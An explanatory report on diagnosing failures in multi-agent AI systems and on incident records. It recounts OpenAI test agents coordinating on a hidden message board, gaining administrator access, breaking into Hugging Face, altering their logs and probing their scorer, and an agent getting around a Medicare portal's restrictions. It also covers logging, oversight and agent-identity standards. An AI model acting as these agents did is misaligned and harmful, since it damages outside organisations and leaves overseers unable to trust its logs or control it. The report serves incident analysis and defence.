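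The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that under this measure, a reported error counts only if both its location and its category match an expert's label. There are more than 20 categories, so a model can find the faulty step and still get no credit, for example because it called a misread search result a hallucination.

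When only the location matters, scores are much higher. *AgentCompass* (2025), written by the makers of a commercial-style debugging tool, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% for location on the general questions and the makers' tool scored 66%. The tool scored only 25% on the programming traces. These self-reported figures measure something different from finding the decisive step in Who&When, because a run with several errors has several correct locations.

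Much depends on the question. Suppose a program examines the release-notes run and reports that the reviewer failed to catch the incorrect heading at step 4.

| What the test asks for | Expected answer | Result for this report |
|---|---|---|
| The decisive error (Who&When) | The summariser, step 3 | Wrong agent and wrong step |
| The missed chance to recover (TraceElephant) | The reviewer, step 4, if checking the version was its job | Right, on that condition |
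| The types of failure (MAST) | Incorrect verification, perhaps with others | Right, but possibly incomplete |
| Every error, with its category (TRAIL) | The summariser's error and the reviewer's | One of two, if the category matches |

Every row of the report is true and useful. A company comparing debugging products should therefore check what each percentage measures before comparing the numbers.

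### When experts disagree about the cause

The "right answer" in these tests is usually an expert's opinion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, which covers 289 failed runs by CaptainAgent teams and Magentic-One. Three specialists independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three specialists and 56.1% by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas about how to do the task. For example, one specialist might expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code.

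The researchers conclude that models scored badly on Who&When because the benchmark allowed only one answer. They had each model diagnose a run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with a ranking of the experts' choices. Their measure of agreement gives more weight to the top of the list, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. On the shorter runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing.

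This is good evidence that models do better than chance, but it doesn't show that the earlier low scores were mainly due to flaws in the benchmark. A score of 0.44 is consistent with many real mistakes, and the new test also gives models credit for finding contributing steps that aren't decisive. A more direct test would check how often models find the steps that all three experts marked.

How much the experts disagree also depends on their instructions. The MP-Bench researchers deliberately gave them no guidance on which perspective to take and let them mark as many steps as they liked. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators practised with shared guidelines, then chose the earliest step that a developer could act on. All three chose the same step in 74% of the multi-agent failures, and at least two agreed in 96%. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers single agents that operate a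 computer, trained researchers agreed on the exact step 86% of the time before discussing their differences. Clear rules probably produce more agreement, but a rule people agree on isn't necessarily the most useful one for repairing the tool.

*LongRCA Bench* (2026) concentrates on long runs and excludes those whose cause the experts couldn't settle. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they apply only to the clearer failures, and developers also have to deal with unclear ones.

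Another solution is to insert the error deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Researchers took successful runs, inserted one mistake in each and kept those that then failed, so there is no dispute about which step was decisive. *BLADE* (2026), a method published in October, uses some of these runs, after removing data that would have revealed where the mistake was.

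Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than those agents make on their own. They also don't cover the most difficult real cases, in which several small faults add up or one agent's omission matters only because of another agent's mistake. A method should therefore do well on both planted and natural failures before anyone relies on it.

### What the log leaves out

Some logs don't contain enough information for anyone to find the cause of a failure. Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 runs and concluded that in at least 21% of them (about 39), a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the recorded outputs. A program that gets those runs right is at least partly guessing or reproducing an expert's guess.

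In the release-notes run, such a log wouldn't show whether the software had passed the summariser the whole list or a shortened version that kept the remark about 3.1 but dropped the line with the current version. The two cases need different repairs, because the summariser misread its material if it received the whole list, but the software gave it bad material if it received the shortened one.

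Chen and colleagues measured the effect by removing information from the TraceElephant logs. The program had the correct answer to the task in each test.

| What the program could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Without agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or details of the system's set-up | 54% | 17% |

The program in these tests was an agent that could search the log and look up individual entries. Even with every available record and the correct answer, it failed to find the step 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues describe the rise in its success rate from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct as a ratio.

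An agent's written reasoning can't replace these records. It may not reflect what drove the agent's action, and Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't show what information the agent had.

The decisive step is harder to find in a long log, even when the log is complete. In the 2025 tests, all three simple methods found almost none of the decisive steps in runs of 93 steps or more. Newer methods do better, but Liao and colleagues had only about ten runs in each length group, so the result of one run changes a score by about ten points.

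In the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, the program found late mistakes more often than early ones. It identified 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. A late mistake is close to the visible failure, while an early one, such as a bad plan, may look reasonable until several other agents have acted on it. Developers most need help with early mistakes, because they can find late ones fairly easily by reading backwards from the end.

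There may also be no visible failure to trace. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tests several multi-agent systems, reports that wrong runs often finish without any error signal. Even when its judging models received the final response and the correct answer, they sometimes disagreed about what went wrong. Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failed runs, so they avoid the problem of noticing that a run failed. In practice, nobody would look for the decisive error in the release-notes run until a customer asked about the 3.1.

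Chen and colleagues also let a program rerun the agents from a suspected step to test its diagnosis. The program then found the correct step 33% of the time, up from 30%, a much smaller gain than it got from seeing the agents' inputs. A builder who can't do both should therefore start by storing exactly what each agent received.

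## Misuse and unauthorised actions: what incident reports show

A badly done task mainly harms the people who wanted the result. But when agents break into someone else's computer or pass on a secret, the person who most needs to know what happened may never have used the tool. That person has no trace to read and may not know that agents were involved.

Three different problems can arise with multi-agent tools. A person can use agents to do harm. An agent can leak data it had permission to read, and some builders hoped a trace would reveal this kind of leak. Agents can also exceed their authorisation even when nobody asked them to do anything harmful.

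| Problem | What the user needs to see | What the developer needs to see | What an affected outsider needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses agents to do harm | Activity she didn't start, if someone has taken over her account | Requests linked across sessions and accounts | When it happened, which systems it affected and what to look for in her own logs |
| An agent discloses data it may read | What is about to leave the company, and who will receive it | What each agent read and what it passed on | Which of her data got out, and to whom |
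| Agents exceed their authorisation | Refused and unusual actions, while she can still stop them | Each agent's permissions, messages and actions | Who ran the agents, what they reached and whether they still have access |

### When a person directs the agents

In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company said it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. The attackers had split the work into small tasks and presented it as legitimate security testing, so the misuse was easier to recognise from the pattern across many requests than from a single request, which could look harmless.

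Anthropic could see that pattern because the requests went through its own service. Outsiders could verify very little because the public report didn't name the victims, set out the evidence for blaming a particular group or list technical traces that other companies could search for. An organisation that Anthropic had notified could check its own logs for a break-in, but everyone else had to trust Anthropic's attribution. If the attackers had run a freely available model on their own computers, no provider would have seen the requests.

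### The attack on Hugging Face

Outsiders affected by an incident may not be able to tell which of the three problems they have. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of agents had broken into its computers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and reports that the company had informed law enforcement. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack, and it described the attacker as "bound by no usage policy". The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

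OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. These agents formed a multi-agent system that nobody had designed, so it had no official orchestrator and no single trace of their exchanges.

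The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August, which also describes several earlier warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first known message asking other agents for help |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the agents' activity; on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
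| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package store; OpenAI replaced it |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumed, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | An alert drew OpenAI's attention to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
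| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

The alert on 19 July was about later activity by agents inside OpenAI's own network, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The connection became clear when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Without the later activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the attack.

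Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own account is milder but compatible. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says that in early July its incident response leaders didn't realise how significant the message board was. Yet responders had already identified the board on 27 June. Somebody at OpenAI had seen the problem at least twice beforehand, so a better display of the messages would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

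### Tracing messages among 1,200 agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how outsiders reconstructed the exchanges. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two people, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

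The investigators relied on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board had about 1.2 million entries, but this count was a poor measure of how much the agents had communicated, because they had broken files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and the reasoning text it produced.

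Matching the two showed which agent had written a message and which agents had read it. The board alone was unreliable for this, because agents signed their messages with names they had invented. The matching also showed that one agent had become an unofficial orchestrator. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and other agents divided these up and passed them on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that originated with this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

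The investigators also checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the actions that had produced them. From this, they estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. This is a sensible check that companies could run on their own audit logs. But it starts from messages on the board, so it can't reveal exchanges elsewhere. METR found some of those and thinks they were a small minority.

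Hugging Face had much less information to work with. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later technical account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had used a computer belonging to another company's customer as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the attack, then matched them with its own records. From these, it established that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests.

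Hugging Face first tried to read the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The agents' actions did not show why they had attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They had found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI also had the reasoning text, but its report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, so investigators can disagree about motives even when they have a complete transcript.

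### What the investigators could not establish

There was far too much material for three people to read. Skimming 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, or almost 11 hours a day for three people over six days. The transcripts were even longer, many of them millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace. By comparison, the log that developers struggled with in the AGDebugger study had 7,200 words.

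METR gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out. Using a different model might have reduced the risk of lies, though not the risk of ordinary errors.

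The records had gaps as well:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number ended early.
- Individual actions had no recorded times. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained the kind of access that might have let them change it. METR thought significant changes unlikely but couldn't exclude them.
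- METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new, empty package store.

Some agents had also tampered with the logs. METR estimates that in more than 7% of the transcripts, the log sometimes showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different copies of the logs. In either case, an audit log is safer if the software that writes it runs somewhere the agents can't reach.

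METR had no authority to pursue every lead. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact information that wasn't already public. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

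According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself had called for wider investigations, in which outsiders would examine whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months. For now, the public has only OpenAI's account of both issues.

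### The Medicare portal: a record nobody had reviewed

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government website. After a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records.

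OpenAI had a record of the run but found the break-in only when it searched its old runs after the Hugging Face attack. The published accounts describe a single agent, so the difficulty was not in tracing messages between agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out what happened after the discovery, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The access took place on 18 June UTC, early on 19 June in eastern Australia. The intervals below use Australian dates.

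| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal report | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal report to the email notifying the government | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to taking the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |
| From the email to informing the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

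OpenAI sent its notice to an address for the public to report security problems, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, saw it. The agency initially rated the impact as low. The first press reports focused on OpenAI's much longer delay, but the documents show that a notice can also go unread after it arrives.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but that he now thought it better to "inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the break-in might never have become known without the email.

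A short message giving the website and the date would have let Services Australia preserve its logs and start looking, though there is a case for checking before sending one, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. Its security team later checked those logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI described. Affected outsiders need to be able to make this check, and each week of delay makes it harder if they delete old logs on a schedule.

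OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection. In this case, unlike the other, the attack was already public because Hugging Face had announced it. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest caution about relying on companies to disclose incidents that nobody else knows about.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one that says the government should "consider" requiring companies to report such incidents within a set time, though some press reports described mandatory reporting as already decided. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't see why the government's own systems failed to detect the break-in.

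### Keeping a confidential report confidential

None of these cases mainly involves an agent disclosing data it was allowed to read. That would happen in the release-notes run if details from the collector's private report on a security hole ended up in the public notes, even though every agent had stayed within its permissions.

The builder could start by limiting permissions, so that the collector can read the report but can't post, and the publisher can post but can't read the report. Neither agent can then leak the report alone, but its contents can still leak through the summariser, which takes text from the collector and passes a draft to the publisher. The builder therefore has to consider where information can travel through the whole chain. It would be safer to give the report to a separate agent that can return only one of a few fixed phrases, such as "security fix, update now".

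Each agent should also have its own credentials for the systems it uses. If all four share one login, the company's document store records that the tool opened the report but not which agent did. Separate credentials also let someone revoke the collector's access without stopping the other agents.

A record of data passed between agents would show what each agent sent, to which agent, and which documents the sender had read. The software could mark as confidential everything an agent writes after opening the report, and block publication of marked text until a person clears it. This would also cover paraphrases, because the mark depends on what the agent has read, not on how the text is worded. However, it would cause false alarms. If the collector reads the report and then lists 40 changes, all 40 are marked, although perhaps only one reveals anything.

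The software should alert someone when marked text reaches the publisher, and that person needs a way to stop the run. Stopping the run has to cancel pending actions and withdraw the agents' credentials. Otherwise, the publisher could still publish a queued page containing the secret after the collector has stopped.

The incident reports support some of these measures better than others.

| Measure | What the cases show | What remains untested |
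|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | OpenAI's network controls refused a direct connection, but agents got out through a service they were allowed to use | Whether OpenAI's new, stricter limits will hold |
| Separate identities | Many of OpenAI's test agents shared one credential, which agents exploited to gain more access | How much separate identities would have helped |
| Records of data passed between agents | Investigators needed both messages and transcripts to follow the work | Marking confidential data and blocking it during a run |
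| Alerts | Alerts led to investigations, but testing continued or resumed before the attack | OpenAI's target of notifying staff within 30 minutes |
| Stop function | Shutting down every version of the main model took days | Stopping runs automatically if nobody responds |

Limiting permissions is the most widely supported safeguard. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends it, along with credentials that expire quickly and monitoring of the accounts that software uses. But limited permissions are not enough. Agents could leave messages on the main board using only the access they needed to install software, so builders have to ask what else each permission makes possible. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July, but agents were exchanging messages again two days later.

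The usefulness of alerts depends on how people respond to them. On 27 June, people who received an alert understood what they were seeing and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule addresses that failure better than more alerts would. A fast response is also important because the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several systems in under 13 hours, on a weekend.

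OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after learning exactly what to look for, and METR did not examine the planned repairs. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's developers hadn't seen.

The evidence is clearest for the stop function. OpenAI began halting the tests on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the main model and closely related models, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. Stopping the agents was also not enough, because on 19 July agents in a new run had found material left behind by earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access. A complete stop therefore includes removing whatever the agents have stored, after copying it for the investigators.

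### How often such events occur

Case reports can't show how often incidents happen, because they give neither a full count of incidents nor the number of runs in which one could have happened. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, so the number might rise simply because the review continued. Anthropic told an Australian hearing that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

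Outsiders can't calculate an exact rate even for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI withheld some of the figures. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The 1,200 agents on the message board would be 6% of the total if there were 20,000 and 2% if there were 60,000.

Neither percentage would apply to a company's release notes. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and given the agents unusually long to work, and the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Agents with impossible tasks seem much more likely to look for a way around the rules, and an ordinary tool may face fewer such tasks. But the Medicare agent had an ordinary task, which was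 to look up public statistics.

OpenAI reports that in its own preliminary tests, models' tendency to break into other systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. If the result holds, with a hundredfold reduction, a type of incident that happened in 1 in 100 test runs would happen in 1 in 10,000 ordinary runs, which is still 100 incidents per million. To measure the real rate, a company would have to review a random sample of ordinary runs and publish how many it examined and what it found.

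## What law and technical standards require to be recorded

A multi-agent tool usually involves several organisations, and each may hold only part of the evidence about who could have prevented a mistake.

### Who could have prevented it

Suppose a customer reads "Version 3.1" on the company's website, concludes that the update isn't out yet and leaves a security hole open for another week. Four parties had some chance of preventing this. The language model's developer could have made the model less likely to misread the remark about an old bug, but probably doesn't know that anyone uses it for release notes. The tool builder wrote the reviewer's instructions and chose what each agent receives. The organisation that deploys the tool decided who checks the page and how much time they get. The person who approves the page had the last chance to catch the error.

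One company can have several of these roles, and it isn't always clear where one role ends. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of HubSpot, whose business customers configure their own agents from its templates. Neither side fully controls the resulting agent, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the customers can't inspect the model.

Recording the approver's name is easy, and someone who has to sign for a page may read it more carefully. But the name does not show whether she had the information, time and power to prevent the error. The approval screen may have shown her the page without the repository's version number. If a proper check takes three minutes and she receives 200 requests a day, she would need ten hours. And if she can only accept or reject, and the notes are due at noon, rejecting the page may not be realistic.

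*Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, adds that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals were meant to provide. NIST bases this on experience with login prompts, which attackers send repeatedly until the victim accepts one, and gives no measurements for agents. It also warns against letting agents work under a person's own account, which would put that person's name in the log even for actions they never saw.

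The objection is convincing if the approver lacked the information, the options or the time to catch the error, but not if she had all three. If the screen showed "3.2" beside "3.1", and she had ten minutes and a button to send the page back, she shares the responsibility. A fair record of an approval therefore has to include what she saw, what she could choose and how long she had.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

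The EU's AI Act divides responsibility mainly between "providers" and "deployers". The provider, usually the tool builder, develops a system or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both.

The logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list covers screening job applications but not writing release notes. Under the text the EU adopted in 2024, five articles would apply to a team of agents that collects, summarises and scores CVs.

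| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events relevant to risks and monitoring, throughout its lifetime | It logs each score and each failed step |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs | They warn that the summariser sometimes drops foreign degrees |
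| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to carry out | People can understand the system's limits, notice faults, resist overreliance, override results and stop the system | A recruiter can reinstate a rejected applicant |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The builder keeps those on its own servers |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The employer trains recruiters and keeps its copy |

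Article 26 answers much of the objection about approvers by requiring the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer that gave an untrained recruiter 200 decisions a day would probably breach its own duty, regardless of who clicked "approve".

Article 12 is less specific about what to store. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, it requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Suppose the summariser omits an applicant's degree and the scoring agent then rejects her. A log of scores would show the rejection but not its cause. Storing the summariser's message would serve the article's purpose, but the article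 doesn't mention messages between agents.

The retention rule has gaps too. An applicant rejected on 1 March may complain in October, a month after the six-month minimum ends. The Act calls for a longer period if the system's purpose justifies it, while data protection law may require earlier deletion. Each party also keeps only the logs under its control. If the agents run on the builder's servers, the employer may hold few of the logs unless its contract gives it access.

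None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm Cooley reports. The duties for many high-risk systems would have started six days later. According to VdA, another law firm, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the CV tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products or serving as their safety components. The National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery among such products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains all five articles.

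Many multi-agent tools will remain outside these duties after 2027, because classification depends on what a system is for, not on how many agents it has or how autonomous they are. Tools that write newsletters, search the literature or help with ordinary programming would normally fall outside. An agent that looks up public health statistics would too, even though one such agent broke into a government portal. In the 2024 wording, a tool in a listed area can also be exempt if it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. A builder who splits CV screening into four small tasks shouldn't rely on this exemption, since the agents together still evaluate applicants.

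Other rules can still apply to these tools, including data protection law and whatever the company has promised its customers.

### What a trace record contains

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives developers a standard format for recording what their software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's name, start and end times, status and a set of labelled details. Every span has its own ID and the ID of the trace it belongs to. Each span except the first also has the ID of its parent, which is usually the operation that started it.

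Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives two rules for multi-agent tools: each agent needs its own name, and the agent that hands over a task records the handover while the agent that receives it records its own work. The record below applies these rules to the release notes. It shortens the IDs and leaves out the times and some of the model calls that a full trace would contain.

| Span | Parent | Agent | Operation | Content, if the builder stores it |
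|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Orchestrator | invoke_workflow release_notes | Publish the notes for version 3.2 |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | invoke_agent collector | Find every change since the last release |
| 3 | 2 | Collector | execute_tool query_repository | Changes, including a bug "first seen in 3.1" |
| 4 | 1 | Orchestrator | invoke_agent summariser | The collector's list |
| 5 | 4 | Summariser | chat example_model | A page headed "Version 3.1" |
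| 6 | 1 | Orchestrator | invoke_agent reviewer | The page |
| 7 | 6 | Reviewer | chat example_model | Approved as clear and complete |
| 8 | 1 | Orchestrator | invoke_agent publisher | The page |
| 9 | 8 | Publisher | execute_tool post_page | Page posted |

The parent IDs let the developer work backwards from the published page. Span 9 belongs to the handover in span 8, which belongs to the run that she started in span 1. If the publisher were another company's agent, the orchestrator would have to send the trace ID and its own span ID with the request. Otherwise nothing would connect the two companies' records.

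Parent IDs show which step started another, but not which information it used. The summariser took "3.1" from the collector's list, but the parent IDs connect spans 3 and 5 only through the orchestrator. Only the content in the last column shows the developer where "3.1" came from, and OpenTelemetry's conventions make storing that content optional. A trace can therefore follow the standard and still lack the agents' inputs. Having those inputs made a large difference when researchers tested how well software can find the step that caused a failure.

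Human decisions can also go unrecorded. Honeycomb lists nine types of operation, from "chat" to "text_completion", and none is an approval by a person. A builder who wants to record who approved the page would have to add fields for it. Products also differ in which fields they require. Honeycomb requires an agent's name and a conversation ID, while Axiom, another monitoring company, asks for them only "when available".

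OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover individual model calls, agent steps, events and measurements such as the number of tokens used. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, calling an agent, running a workflow and using a tool. Recent additions include evaluation results in version 1.38, steps that retrieve information in 1.40 and workflows in 1.41, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

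In April 2026, the agent conventions still had the status "Development", so the names could change. Version 1.37 had already renamed "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". If a company updates its software partway through a six-month archive, a search for the new name could miss the records made before the update. The conventions also don't specify how long to keep a trace or who may alter it, so using them isn't enough to produce an audit log.

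### Showing outsiders which agent acted

The release-notes trace helps the company that owns it, but when an agent visits someone else's website, the site's owner sees only a request. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers for this situation. An identifier could be a line attached to each request, stating that an AI agent sent it and perhaps which one. It could point to an "agent card" listing the agent's user, deployer, permissions and goal, along with test results for the underlying system.

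In one example, a regulator receives reports that an agent is running a financial scam. If the transactions contain an identifier, the regulator can find the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Identifiers work together with activity logs. The deployer records the agent's inputs and outputs, and the provider of each outside service records the requests it receives. Comparing these records can show whether an agent did something the deployer's log omits. Chan and colleagues also point out that an agent can start other agents or continue another agent's work, so an investigator may have to combine several logs.

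The proposal depends on cooperation, because a criminal can leave the identifier off, copy someone else's or run a downloadable model without any deployer. A digital signature prevents copying, because the website can check it against a published key. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented at the end of 2025, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable identifying details and network addresses, and six sent requests that resembled those of an ordinary Chrome user.

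Chan and colleagues presented their measures as options for further research and did not call for immediate adoption. Some of the same ideas have since reached NIST.

### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reported on a programme to promote industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The same month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to connect each action to the person who authorised it. Their project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, although Hugging Face would have needed help with that problem.

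Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that more than 600 responses followed. Under the principles, published on 27 October, each agent has its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it can't change.

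A common way to make a record tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character changes. Each new entry's fingerprint also includes the previous one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone replaces "3.1" with "3.2" in entry 5, the fingerprints of entry 5 and every later entry no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Some of OpenAI's agents had made their logs show commands other than the ones they ran, and a hash chain would have preserved those false entries.

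NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles. In November 2026, it was still inviting comments on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies now have to use for AI.) NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, so companies don't yet have a finished NIST design to follow.

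Separate guidance on incidents appeared on 16 October. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices from NIST and two US security agencies, including limited access, ways to stop agents quickly and channels through which outsiders can report problems. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though deployers can use them too. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules. If an attacker hides instructions in a webpage and an agent follows them, those actions count as instructed, so the definition doesn't cover them.

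TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company executive, objects that this leaves out the organisations that agents break into. He recommends that they treat an agent's account as an unverified claim and rely on logs from the systems it entered. He also wants them to keep those logs for longer, since OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 84 days after it happened and Google took about four months to confirm another. If logs were deleted after 90 days, the Australian ones would have had six days left when OpenAI reported the break-in, and those from the start of the other incident would have been gone. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but that doesn't affect these calculations.

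### What developers disclose

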